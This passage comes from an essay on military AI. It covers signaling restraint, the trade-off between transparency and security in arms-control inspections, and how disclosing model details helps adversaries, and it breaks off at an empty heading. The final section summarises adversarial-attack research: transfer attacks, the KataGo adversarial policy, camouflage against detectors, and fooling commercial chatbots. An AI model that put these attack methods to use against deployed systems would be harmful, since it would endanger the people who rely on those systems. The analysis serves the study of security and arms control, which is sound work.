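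Chip accounting is more promising because it burdens governments with something to hide more than others. A government with nothing to hide loses some privacy, while one with a secret programme has to disguise it or stop. Quek points out that spreading a signal's burden over time can create a commitment problem, because the state may stop bearing it. For example, a government could shut out the inspectors a month before it attacks, though that would at least give its rival a month's warning.

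Alternative designs are probably the most useful entry in CSET's list, though the least specific. A ministry could build concrete sites for its interceptors, wired to local radars and the electricity grid. These would be expensive to build, but the ministry would recover the money through years of cheap air defence as long as its forces stayed at home. If the army wanted to advance, it would need to buy a second set of launchers on trucks. The initial expense is therefore a reducible cost that rewards restraint, unlike the bomb shelters in Quek's example, which reward fighting.

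CSET also warns that a government does not control every signal its rivals receive. Private companies lead much of AI development and may see the costs of signaling differently. For example, a ministry can insist that a person approves every launch while its supplier advertises that the system could run without human approval.

### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

Fearon and Quek mostly had threats in mind. Yoder argues that their ideas work less well for promises of restraint, because reassurance faces obstacles that threats largely avoid.

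Shifting power is one obstacle to signalling restraint credibly. A rising state with hostile aims has a strong incentive to behave well while it is weak, since its rivals could otherwise unite to hold it back. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong. In the early 2000s China had shown no significant wish to overturn the international order, but some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have cooperated then to keep growing. Similarly, an army with mediocre drones that accepts limits on their use may be waiting for better ones. A rising state's threats do not have this problem, because the state will only become more willing to fight as it gains power.

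Honest states also give up more to reassure a rival than to threaten one. A leader who intends to carry out a threat loses nothing by making it in public, and weapons bought to show resolve are useful if war comes. But the gestures scholars recommend for reassurance, such as cutting forces or forgoing efficient offensive weapons, leave even a benign state more vulnerable. A ministry that scraps its long-range drones to calm one neighbour can no longer use them against another. Publics are also more likely to punish a leader for backing down from a threat than for abandoning a concession to a rival. Benign states will therefore often limit themselves to small gestures that hostile states can copy, and a rival that understands this will end up nearer 55% than 86%.

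The remaining obstacle is that a rival may not know which issue motivates an act. Yoder's example is China's push for control of the South China Sea, which could reflect an interest in natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control of shipping. The United States would worry much less if the motive were resources or identity, so China has reason to emphasise those whatever its real motive. Nazi Germany similarly claimed in the 1930s that it only wanted to unite ethnic Germans.

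States making demands have the opposite incentive, because they want concessions on what they care about most. In a model by the political scientist Robert Trager, a state that admits it cares less about one of two issues gives up its chance of winning on that issue, which makes it more believable on the other. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible.

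This ambiguity is common in military AI. A government that keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions might do so out of goodwill towards its rival, or only because it fears malfunctions. The rival can welcome the decision either way, but it learns little about whether the same government would send autonomous drones over a disputed island.

Yoder allows that reassurance is possible. A declining power could apply some containment regardless of how its rival behaves, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be benign. It could also withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does there. Withdrawal resembles Kydd's first round because it offers a hostile state something it would want to take now, but it would also put the people who live in the region at risk.

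### When future power or future leaders change the bargain

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a more extreme case, in which other countries believe that powerful AI will soon let the United States defeat them without fear of serious retaliation. Those countries might attack first to stop the United States from gaining this decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage will necessarily be possible, but they ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use one to threaten their survival.

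They identify two difficulties. The power shift problem is that a signal has to indicate how the United States would act after AI had made it far stronger, when penalties that seem large today might no longer matter. The type shift problem is that the government's character may change, because new people take office or the same people develop new ambitions.

The power shift problem is especially damaging to sunk costs as a signal of restraint. To adapt their model with invented numbers, suppose that a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and that an aggressive American government would gain 50 by exploiting its advantage. A restrained government would spend up to 10 on a signal that averted the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then gain the 50. Any sum large enough to deter the aggressive government from signaling would deter the restrained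 one first. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

This is compatible with Kydd because the hostile state gives up different things in the two models. In Kydd's first round it passes up an immediate gain, while burned money hurts both types equally. Kydd's mechanism also weakens as the stakes of the main round grow. If they are very large, every first step is small by comparison, and a hostile state will prefer to wait.

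Tied hands could work if the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 50. Both types of government would then accept the penalty to avoid war, and neither would exploit its advantage. The rival would still not know which type it faced, but it would be safe from both, so reassurance does not always require a government to reveal its true character. However, Patell and Guest doubt that the loss of reputation alone could be so large a penalty, because a country that dominated the world might care little about its reputation.

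Reducible costs, which a state can recover by keeping its word, may be a more promising way to signal restraint. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough to make the signal credible, and an aggressive US government might recapture them.

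The type shift problem would remain even with a perfect signal. Suppose war would cost the rival 10 and the loss of its sovereignty 100. Even if it is certain that today's American government is restrained, it does better to attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that the government will turn aggressive before the advantage arrives. (In general, it holds back only if that chance is no greater than the cost of war divided by the cost of being overrun.)

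American policy on AI has moved back and forth. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* recounts that President Trump ordered officials in January 2025 to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, but a memorandum of June 2026 introduced restrictions that his earlier directives had avoided. According to Fudan University, a White House document known as Memorandum 11 requires the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and then review it every year. There are good technical reasons for frequent reviews, but they also mean that a directive that reassures a rival could be replaced every year.

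Patell and Guest mainly reply that real rivals would be much less certain than the ones in their model. Real rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use the advantage against them. If the rival in the example sees only a 20% chance that the advantage will ever exist, it can tolerate a 50% chance of a turn towards aggression. It might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint would not have to last forever.

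They also suggest combining several weak measures, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that define how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and first strikes. Some of this could backfire. For example, changing the directive on autonomous weapons might lead rivals to think the United States had discovered a new capability.

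More speculatively, Patell and Guest discuss weapons that cannot fire unless an enemy attacks first. Such a weapon would have to identify who attacked first, and either side might try to deceive it. A drone that shuts down when it crosses a border only has to track its location. This limit would suit the defence ministry's interceptors, but the rival would still need to know that no later update had removed it.

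The power shift problem is much milder for this ministry, because a few hundred interceptors will not let it dominate anyone, and losing trade or angering allies should still matter to it. The type shift problem still applies in full, because an election or a coup could give a different government control of the same drones overnight.

### When cheap talk is worth hearing

Cheap talk can be more credible between rivals that deal with each other for decades, as most do, than between states that meet once and want opposite things. Suppose a government would gain 4 units once by lying about where its drones are, but gains 1 unit every year that it is believed. If it cares about the next five years and expects one exposed lie to ruin its credibility for all of them, it should tell the truth. This would not restrain a government that expects a single decisive war soon, or one that doubts anyone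 will discover the lie.

Patell and Guest similarly regard diplomatic statements as noisy evidence with some value. A record of restraint makes later assurances more credible, and regular talks help with the type shift problem because a rival can hear whether a new government repeats what the old one said. Talks also give a state some idea of whether anyone believes it. Patell and Guest still treat diplomacy as a complement to costlier measures.

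A statement can also become a costly signal through what other people do in response. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a model in which well-meaning leaders can reveal their preferences just by saying they intend to cooperate, provided that companies under competitive pressure make expensive changes in expectation of that cooperation. If drone manufacturers closed their production lines after a minister promised to stop buying strike drones, the promise would be harder to reverse. A manufacturer that thought the minister was bluffing would presumably keep its lines open, and the rival state might notice.

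Shared interests are probably the best reason to take cheap talk seriously. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), reporting on a workshop about confidence-building measures for AI, list accidents, inadvertent escalation and unintentional conflict among the ways large AI models could undermine the security of states. Even bitter rivals usually want to avoid a war that neither chose. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that their statement was brief and non-binding, but also that the two governments had not agreed on as much about any other shared problem in fifteen years. Each could find the other's promise plausible because keeping it was in the other's interest anyway.

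Statements of this kind tell a rival more about particular facts and plans than about a state's type. Suppose the ministry calls its rival to say that an interceptor has lost its navigation signal, is drifting across the border and may be shot down. A hostile ministry that was not ready for war would make the same call, so the rival learns something useful about the drone but nothing about the ministry's character. CNAS (2024) asks how states might share the results of accidents and near-accidents with uncrewed systems, which would extend the idea to the aftermath of an incident. But a ministry about to launch a raid would also want its neighbour to think that the first drones were strays, so the call is believable for one drone and much less so for fifty.

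## The trade-off between proving compliance and staying secure

A rival that doubts a ministry's word can ask to send inspectors. They could count the interceptor launchers and check that none has moved towards the border. They would also learn where the launchers stand, how many crews are on duty and which radar the whole site depends on, all of which would be useful in an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this problem the transparency–security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, and argue that it is the main obstacle to agreements limiting weapons.

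Fearon argued that two states could usually find a bargain both prefer to fighting, and the same argument applies to arming. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals that arm in step often end up roughly where they started. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely prove that they are complying with an arms limit by letting the other side inspect. They think the usual explanation for the lack of limits, that each state fears the other would cheat, is incomplete because inspections can show that a state is not cheating.

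### Coe and Vaynman's model

The model has two states, A and B. B can build up its arms, and A can watch B and respond. In each period they divide a set of disputed issues, and each wants the larger share. A either offers a division or takes a costly action that ends the game, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in arms.

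An investment costs B *k* and succeeds with probability λ. B reveals a success at once because it wants to bargain with its new strength. If the investment fails, A still detects it with probability τ<sub>c</sub> when B is closed to monitoring and a higher probability τ<sub>o</sub> when B is open. Both sides value the future a little less than the present, by a factor δ.

Without a deal, B stays closed and invests in arms, and A either tolerates this or fights. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A expects anyway. Secrecy is therefore poor evidence that a state has a forbidden programme.

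In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A offers it a better share. In a closed deal, A relies on unilateral monitoring, meaning what it can learn from spies, satellites and intercepted messages. In an open deal, B also cooperates with the monitoring, for example by admitting inspectors or reporting data.

Any deal must meet a transparency requirement, which means A's chance of catching B cheating must be high enough that B does better by complying. An open deal must also meet a security requirement, which means monitoring must not improve A's prospects in a conflict so much that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. The first requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring and the second a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, because any inspection thorough enough to satisfy A is too dangerous for B.

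Neither state needs to be hostile for this to happen. The model has no hidden types, and the only thing A cannot see is whether B is investing. With enough monitoring, A does not have to trust B, since it would catch B in time. But A cannot commit itself to ignoring a military advantage that inspections give it. The two states must disagree about something, but a border dispute between neighbours with no wish to conquer each other would be enough. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm and monitor. In that version, a severe trade-off for either state can prevent a mutual deal.

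### A worked case

Coe and Vaynman use only algebra, so these numbers are invented. Let the disputed issues be worth 1 in each period and the discount factor δ be 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. War is worth 8 to A and 1 to B, so fighting destroys 1. Once B has armed, war is worth 7 to B. Each attempt to arm costs *k* = 0.02 and succeeds with probability λ = 0.1, and A's own intelligence detects a failed attempt with probability τ<sub>c</sub> = 0.2. With these values, A would rather fight than let B arm in peace, so the alternative to a deal is war.

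A closed deal fails because B expects to gain more than it loses by cheating. An attempt to arm gives B a 10% chance of raising its war value by 6, which is worth 0.54 after discounting, or 0.52 after paying for the attempt. If A discovers the attempt, B loses at most the 1 that the deal saved by avoiding war. The chance of discovery is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28, so the expected loss after discounting is at most 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.252. To deter B, A would need to detect about 53% of failed attempts instead of 20%.

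Now suppose B admits inspectors, and each unit of added detection moves an amount *c* from B's war value to A's. (A rise in detection from 0.2 to 0.6 is 0.4 of a unit.)

| Leak to A per unit of detection (*c*) | Detection A needs | Highest detection safe for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | Any level | Deal possible |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | Any level | Deal possible |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.41 | No deal |

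The leak raises the minimum slightly, because a stronger A must receive more under the deal, which leaves B less to lose by arming. It affects the maximum much more. When *c* is 2 and detection is 0.63, A's war value rises to about 8.85. B could instead expel the inspectors and try to arm before A reacts, which is worth about 1.58 to B. Together they require 10.43, but there is only 10 to share. When *c* is 0.5 and detection is 0.55, they require about 9.75, so some division satisfies both. No deal is possible once *c* passes roughly 1.1.

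### Iraq's inspections, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and accept inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the end of sanctions to disarmament. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States was never convinced that Iraq had suspended them, and invaded in 2003.

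Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States could not have relied on its own intelligence. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect. A deal therefore needed very intrusive inspections.

Those inspections threatened Saddam's life. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. The United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

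Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting the regime. In the model, A knows exactly how much inspections would hurt B, so A learns nothing new from a refusal. The Americans did not know how much inspections would hurt Iraq, and the obstruction made them more suspicious of a government that had already disarmed.

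Saddam had other reasons to obstruct. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010), blocking inspectors for an hour or two while his officials cleared a site risked only more sanctions and very limited strikes. He wanted to escape sanctions while conceding as little access as possible. The article adds that he believed Washington must already know the state of his programmes. These reasons are compatible with fear for his safety, but they weaken Coe and Vaynman's claim that only the trade-off gave Iraq grounds to refuse thorough inspections. A government that hoped to restart its programmes had an obvious reason to dislike permanent monitoring.

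### Why the interwar powers limited only warships

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties but failed to limit armies or air forces. The naval treaties did not provide for inspections, but battleships took years to build, usually in open yards, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one soon. Spies could miss a ship that was slightly over the weight limit, but a small excess mattered little.

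Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count. Conscription gave France a large reserve of trained mechanics for its air force, and factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have helped, as they had in Germany after the Treaty of Versailles. British officials thought Allied supervision there worked well enough that they worried about its withdrawal.

But Britain did not want inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. British ministers also worried about France, which Britain had promised under the Treaty of Locarno to defend against German attack. If the French saw how little Britain had, they would doubt the promise. Openness can therefore harm a state by revealing its weakness to a friendly state. The United States had a similar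 worry that Japan might learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons suggests another explanation, that governments limited the weapons best suited to attack. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in British and American records. The powers discussed which weapons were offensive, but each described the ones it relied on most as defensive.

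### The superpowers learn what they can safely show

Officials on both sides of the Cold War understood the trade-off early. In a 1951 report, the CIA observed that thorough inspections would reduce Soviet concealment but disclose more American secrets, and it tried to estimate which side would gain more from the information that inspectors picked up by accident. The Soviet Union described the same trade-off in a 1959 disarmament proposal.

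In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces, but the talks failed over inspections. In 1972 they agreed to limits in SALT I without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites, which had made American monitoring good enough for a deal that didn't require them. The satellites could reliably see launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines.

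In later work, Vaynman and Volpe attribute the same success mainly to the growing visible difference between missiles and space launchers. Both changes happened in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate using these two cases. The Soviet Union also had fewer weapons than the United States in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it behind, so it had a reason to refuse even if it had no secrets to protect.

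The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles provide a closer test. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone were not enough to verify compliance. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then began to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar in the United States, and the CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether. Critics called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory.

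In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators narrowed the access. Each side would station inspectors at the gate of one missile factory. The Soviet factory made the SS-20, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers designed an X-ray device that could measure the second stage through the missile's closed canister. The Soviets later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the parties had agreed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe another instrument that told the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted.

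Soviet political leaders had also come to believe that much of their military secrecy protected the army from embarrassment and did little to protect the country. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders outvoted him.

### How far these cases support the theory

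The documents show that officials recognised the trade-off and sometimes rejected inspections because of it. The INF case is particularly good evidence because, less than a month before the treaty was complete, the two sides had settled most other terms but were still arguing about which sites inspectors could enter. It also allows a comparison of the same countries and missiles over a few years. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds, and he wanted better relations with the United States for many reasons.

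The cases cannot show how often the trade-off prevents agreements. Coe and Vaynman picked them for their variety, and they judged from historical records whether each trade-off was mild or severe, knowing how the talks had ended. By their figure, these arms races account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, but that measures the size of the cases, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

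Negotiating records, if taken at face value, can also overstate how much openness the Americans thought safe. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted on its own territory, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look unreasonable. Soviet records are much thinner, so the Soviet half of the account rests more on memoirs and public statements.

### Applying the model to military AI

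Coe and Vaynman did not write about AI, but three of their conditions apply well to it: how quickly a state can make progress in secret, how closely the military work resembles civilian work, and which other secrets are close to what inspectors must see.

The speed of covert progress strongly affects whether a deal is possible. Suppose that in the worked case B's chance of arming in one period rises from 10% to 15%, while *c* stays at 0.5. The detection A needs rises from 0.55 to about 0.92, and the safe maximum falls to about 0.44, so a deal that was comfortably possible no longer exists. Inspections leak no more than before, but expelling the inspectors and racing to arm has become more attractive to B.

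In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to let armed forces convert civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months. This seems plausible for a state that already owns the drones and only has to change their software, but less so for one that still needs factories and parts to build ten thousand of them.

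The wording of a limit therefore affects how much monitoring it needs. Coe and Vaynman note that a state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowed none, because one extra weapon would make less difference. A cap of 400 interceptors has the same advantage, since 20 hidden ones would matter little. A rule that no interceptor may choose ground targets is much harder to monitor, because one forbidden software update could give all 400 that ability overnight.

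Because military AI work resembles civilian work, unilateral monitoring is less effective and inspectors have to look more closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that examining a company's public products would miss violations that never reach the public. INF inspectors could settle their question with a physical measurement, but Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent yet, because methods for interpreting the internals of neural networks do not produce evidence that all experts would accept.

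False alarms add to this difficulty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, A never mistakes an innocent B for a cheat, and they say a modest error rate would not change their results much. But if a navigation update for a delivery drone often looks like a targeting update, A may punish B even when B complies, which gives B less reason to join.

How much an inspection reveals depends on what other secrets are kept near the AI model. Vaynman and Volpe expect that checking a large model would mean disclosing its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, and AI's high integration adds to the exposure. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites in a country with a free press than at military bases in a secretive one. The nuclear deal with Iran followed this pattern. It provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but no monitoring of the military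 bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

B may not know the size of the leak when it signs. Daley warns that a rival could keep monitoring data and analyse it years later with better AI. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A cautious state would assume the worst, which raises its estimate of *c* and may lead it to reject a deal that was safe.

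Better monitoring tools do not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) distinguishes tools that work from outside a country from those that need its consent. Outside tools make possible agreements that require less access to the country. A tool that works inside the country can expose more of its secrets, unless the host can control what the tool collects and check that the limit holds. To convince the host, the monitoring state might have to explain how its sensor works, which could also be secret. If a technology makes concealment easier, the monitoring state will ask for more intrusive access.

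The ministry with the interceptors faces a mild trade-off if it promises to keep the launchers fixed, because inspectors would learn little that they could not see by satellite. The trade-off is severe if the promise is about what the vision program will attack, since proving compliance might require handing over the program. If the ministry refuses to hand it over, the rival may suspect it of hiding a forbidden weapon, as the Americans suspected Iraq.

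### Domestic politics and the pursuit of advantage

Many historians of arms control put more weight on domestic politics. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and as Daley notes, neither came from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

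Coe and Vaynman reply that such disputes are difficult only because of the trade-off. If inspections were harmless, both governments could accept whatever level the most sceptical faction demanded. This argument holds for sceptics who sincerely fear cheating, but not for people who oppose the limit itself, since they can demand more each time they get what they asked for.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes officials who used negotiations to gain an advantage. During the SALT talks, the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed the United States could build much better missile defences than the Soviet Union. They supported strict limits in 1969 because Congress seemed unlikely to pay for a large system. When Congress appeared willing to fund four sites, they asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The 1972 treaty allowed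 each country two sites.

That treaty also let both sides keep testing missile defences, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify. Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating because they wanted to build a better system later. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the transparency requirement, or need for monitoring, depends on how tempting it is to cheat, but here the Americans accepted weaker monitoring to preserve their own options.

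The pursuit of advantage can also help states reach agreement. Maurer points out that the Washington Naval Treaty gave the United States a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, but an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific strengthened Japan in its own region. Easy monitoring made the bargain possible, but the two states wanted it because each gained something from it.

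Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it through a deal that reflects the likely result of an arms race, because a deal costs less than racing. For this to work, the two sides must roughly agree on what the result would be. If both expect to win, neither will accept the terms the other thinks fair. Their model avoids this problem by assuming that both sides know everything except whether B is investing.

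Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the main obstacle arises before states even discuss inspections. Today's leaders have not had a scare like the Cuban missile crisis to make the lack of an agreement seem dangerous. They also worry that if they look eager for an agreement, the other side will demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine.

Similar doubts already affect the debate about AI. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that counting and capping weapons is the wrong approach to a general-purpose technology, and that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tries to catch up. Even perfect inspections of Chinese data centres will not reassure an American official who believes this, because they could show that China was keeping its promise but not why it had made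 it.

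## How disclosure can help an adversary defeat an AI system

An inspector who learns where a launcher is can help an attacker destroy it. If the launcher depends on a learned system (software trained on examples), some information can also help an attacker make the software fail without touching the launcher. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that military reconnaissance increasingly relies on learned object detectors. Patterns designed to fool these detectors can therefore help an army but also threaten it.

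### Why learned systems fail

Engineers teach a program to recognise trucks from examples rather than written rules. They show it thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it labels most of them correctly. The program may then do badly on unfamiliar pictures, such as trucks in snow if all the training pictures came from summer. It may also rely on visual patterns that people ignore, so a change that would not confuse a person can still change its answer.

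Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on pictures they had altered without using inside knowledge of the models. The alterations fooled even the best model about 10% of the time. When the researchers laid geometric shapes over the pictures, six human volunteers still got more than 93% right, while most of the models tested alongside them did much worse. A model ten times larger was fooled only about 13 percentage points less often, and ten times more training data reduced the rate by only about three points.

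Inside knowledge makes such failures easier to find. Suppose one disguise in a thousand hides a truck from a drone. An army with a copy of the drone's software could test a thousand disguises in an afternoon. Without a copy, it would have to drive disguised trucks past the real drone and lose most of them. Or it could train a stand-in model on whatever data it can find and hope that any disguise that fools the stand-in also fools the drone. Researchers say an attack "transfers" when this works. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* describes how the American standards agency classifies attackers by how much they know about a system, from "white-box" attackers who know all of it to "black-box" attackers with limited access.

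### How the Go programs lost

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. This opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The opponent lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which KataGo did not detect was in danger.

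Access to KataGo mattered a great deal. The same opponent won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs, which it had never trained against. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying records of the opponent's games, and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Other people have since used the trick against several other programs.

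### What each disclosure is worth to an attacker

The table lists disclosures roughly from least to most helpful to an adversary. The ranking is partly a judgement, because researchers have measured the value of data and model access much more carefully than the value of policies or test reports.

| Disclosure | What an attacker can do with it | Likely help |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Learn which uses need a person's approval | Very low, unless it gives exact conditions |
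| Test procedure | Look for situations that the testers left out | Low |
| Aggregate results | Decide how large an attack to send | Low |
| Failure cases | Repeat a failure that has already happened | High if the failure is easy to reproduce |
| Training data | Build a more accurate stand-in | Moderate to high |
| Query access | Try out ideas and keep those that work | Very high |
| Full weights | Search in private for as long as it likes | Highest |

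The case against publishing test procedures and results rests mostly on argument. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, warn that disclosing the measures a system is optimised for can make them easier to game. For example, if a ministry reveals which twelve types of drone it tested its interceptors against, a rival could build a different type. An overall success rate could help the rival decide how many drones to send, although it doesn't show which ones get through. If the interceptors stop 92% of drones and the rival wants four to arrive, it would need to send about fifty.

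Failure cases could belong higher in the table when the attacker has no AI laboratory. The Go expert needed only game records and skill at the game. A report that a drone repeatedly mistook a certain kind of trailer for a bus would be just as easy to use. It would be much safer to report only that the drone failed on 3% of pictures, without showing them.

Experiments suggest that knowing a model's training data helps attackers. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked programs that identify faked faces. Their strongest attack succeeded 67% of the time when the attacker's model design and image source both differed from the target's. This rose to 90% when the image source matched and to 99.6% when the design matched too. Matching the design alone did not help. These figures are only a rough guide to the value of training data, because all the detectors had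 learned from one collection of images and the team simulated a less informed attacker by testing on another. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested models protected by a specially prepared training set. The models classified more than 82% of attacked images correctly when the attacker did not know that set, but as few as 53% when the attacker did.

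Even a summary of a model's training data can help an attacker. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) describe trying to test large companies' models without knowing what data to train a stand-in model on. In their later experiments, attacks worked less well when the stand-in had been trained on a different mix of categories from the target's. A ministry that discloses that 5% of its training pictures show tanks therefore gives an attacker a little of the information they need.

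A ministry might also name the public model on which it built a weapon, perhaps only in a press release, so an attacker would not have to guess. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports a preliminary test of attacks designed around CLIP, a widely used public model that links images to text. The attacks succeeded 82% of the time against a system using CLIP to process images, but 39% to 52% of the time against systems using three alternatives. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), success ranged from about 16% to 46% depending on the attack and on which public model served as the stand-in for the target.

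The Go results suggest that query access can be almost as useful as the weights. But the attackers had their own copy of KataGo, so they could try any position as often as they liked. A ministry that lets an ally submit two hundred pictures to a monitored system gives away far less, and it can review what the ally submitted. Once it publishes the weights, it can't limit or monitor how they are used, and it can't take them back.

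### What attackers can do without inside knowledge

The harm from a disclosure depends on how well an attacker could do without it. A disclosure can add at most ten percentage points to the success rate of an attacker who already succeeds 90% of the time, but it can help one who succeeds 7% of the time much more.

Attackers without inside knowledge of a model can now often fool it with altered digital images. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports success rates of 80%, 64% and 54% against three closed commercial models, compared with at most 11% for earlier methods. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5 and two other OpenAI models, using only public versions of CLIP as stand-ins. Newer models are also vulnerable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet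 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, but these examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens.

Fooling a camera in the physical world is harder. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial car models against published methods of hiding road signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

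One likely reason, which the researchers had not expected, was that the cars remembered a detected sign until they had driven past it. An attack therefore had to hide the sign every time the car checked for one. If a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign on each of twenty independent checks, it has only about a 12% chance of hiding it on all of them. The same memory makes false signs more effective, because the car has to detect a false sign only once. An enemy that learned of a similar feature in a drone might give up on camouflage and build decoys. Details of the system around a model can therefore be as sensitive as the model itself.

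Tests from overhead, which resemble military surveillance more closely, give mixed results. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed decals designed to hide vehicles from aerial cameras. The decals had a 12.1% success rate in simulation. A physical test did not detect this effect, but it could not rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%. The researchers cite two earlier studies that found such attacks harder to carry out, or much less effective, in the physical world. But *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that camouflage designed against known detectors cut the detection scores of other detectors by at least 47.1%. That figure comes from edited images, but projecting the patterns onto model vehicles also made a detector less confident.

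Most weapons have to recognise physical objects through sensors, and attackers who lack knowledge of the model still struggle to fool systems that do this. Secrecy about a military model therefore probably protects it more than the results on commercial chatbots suggest.

### The case against security by obscurity

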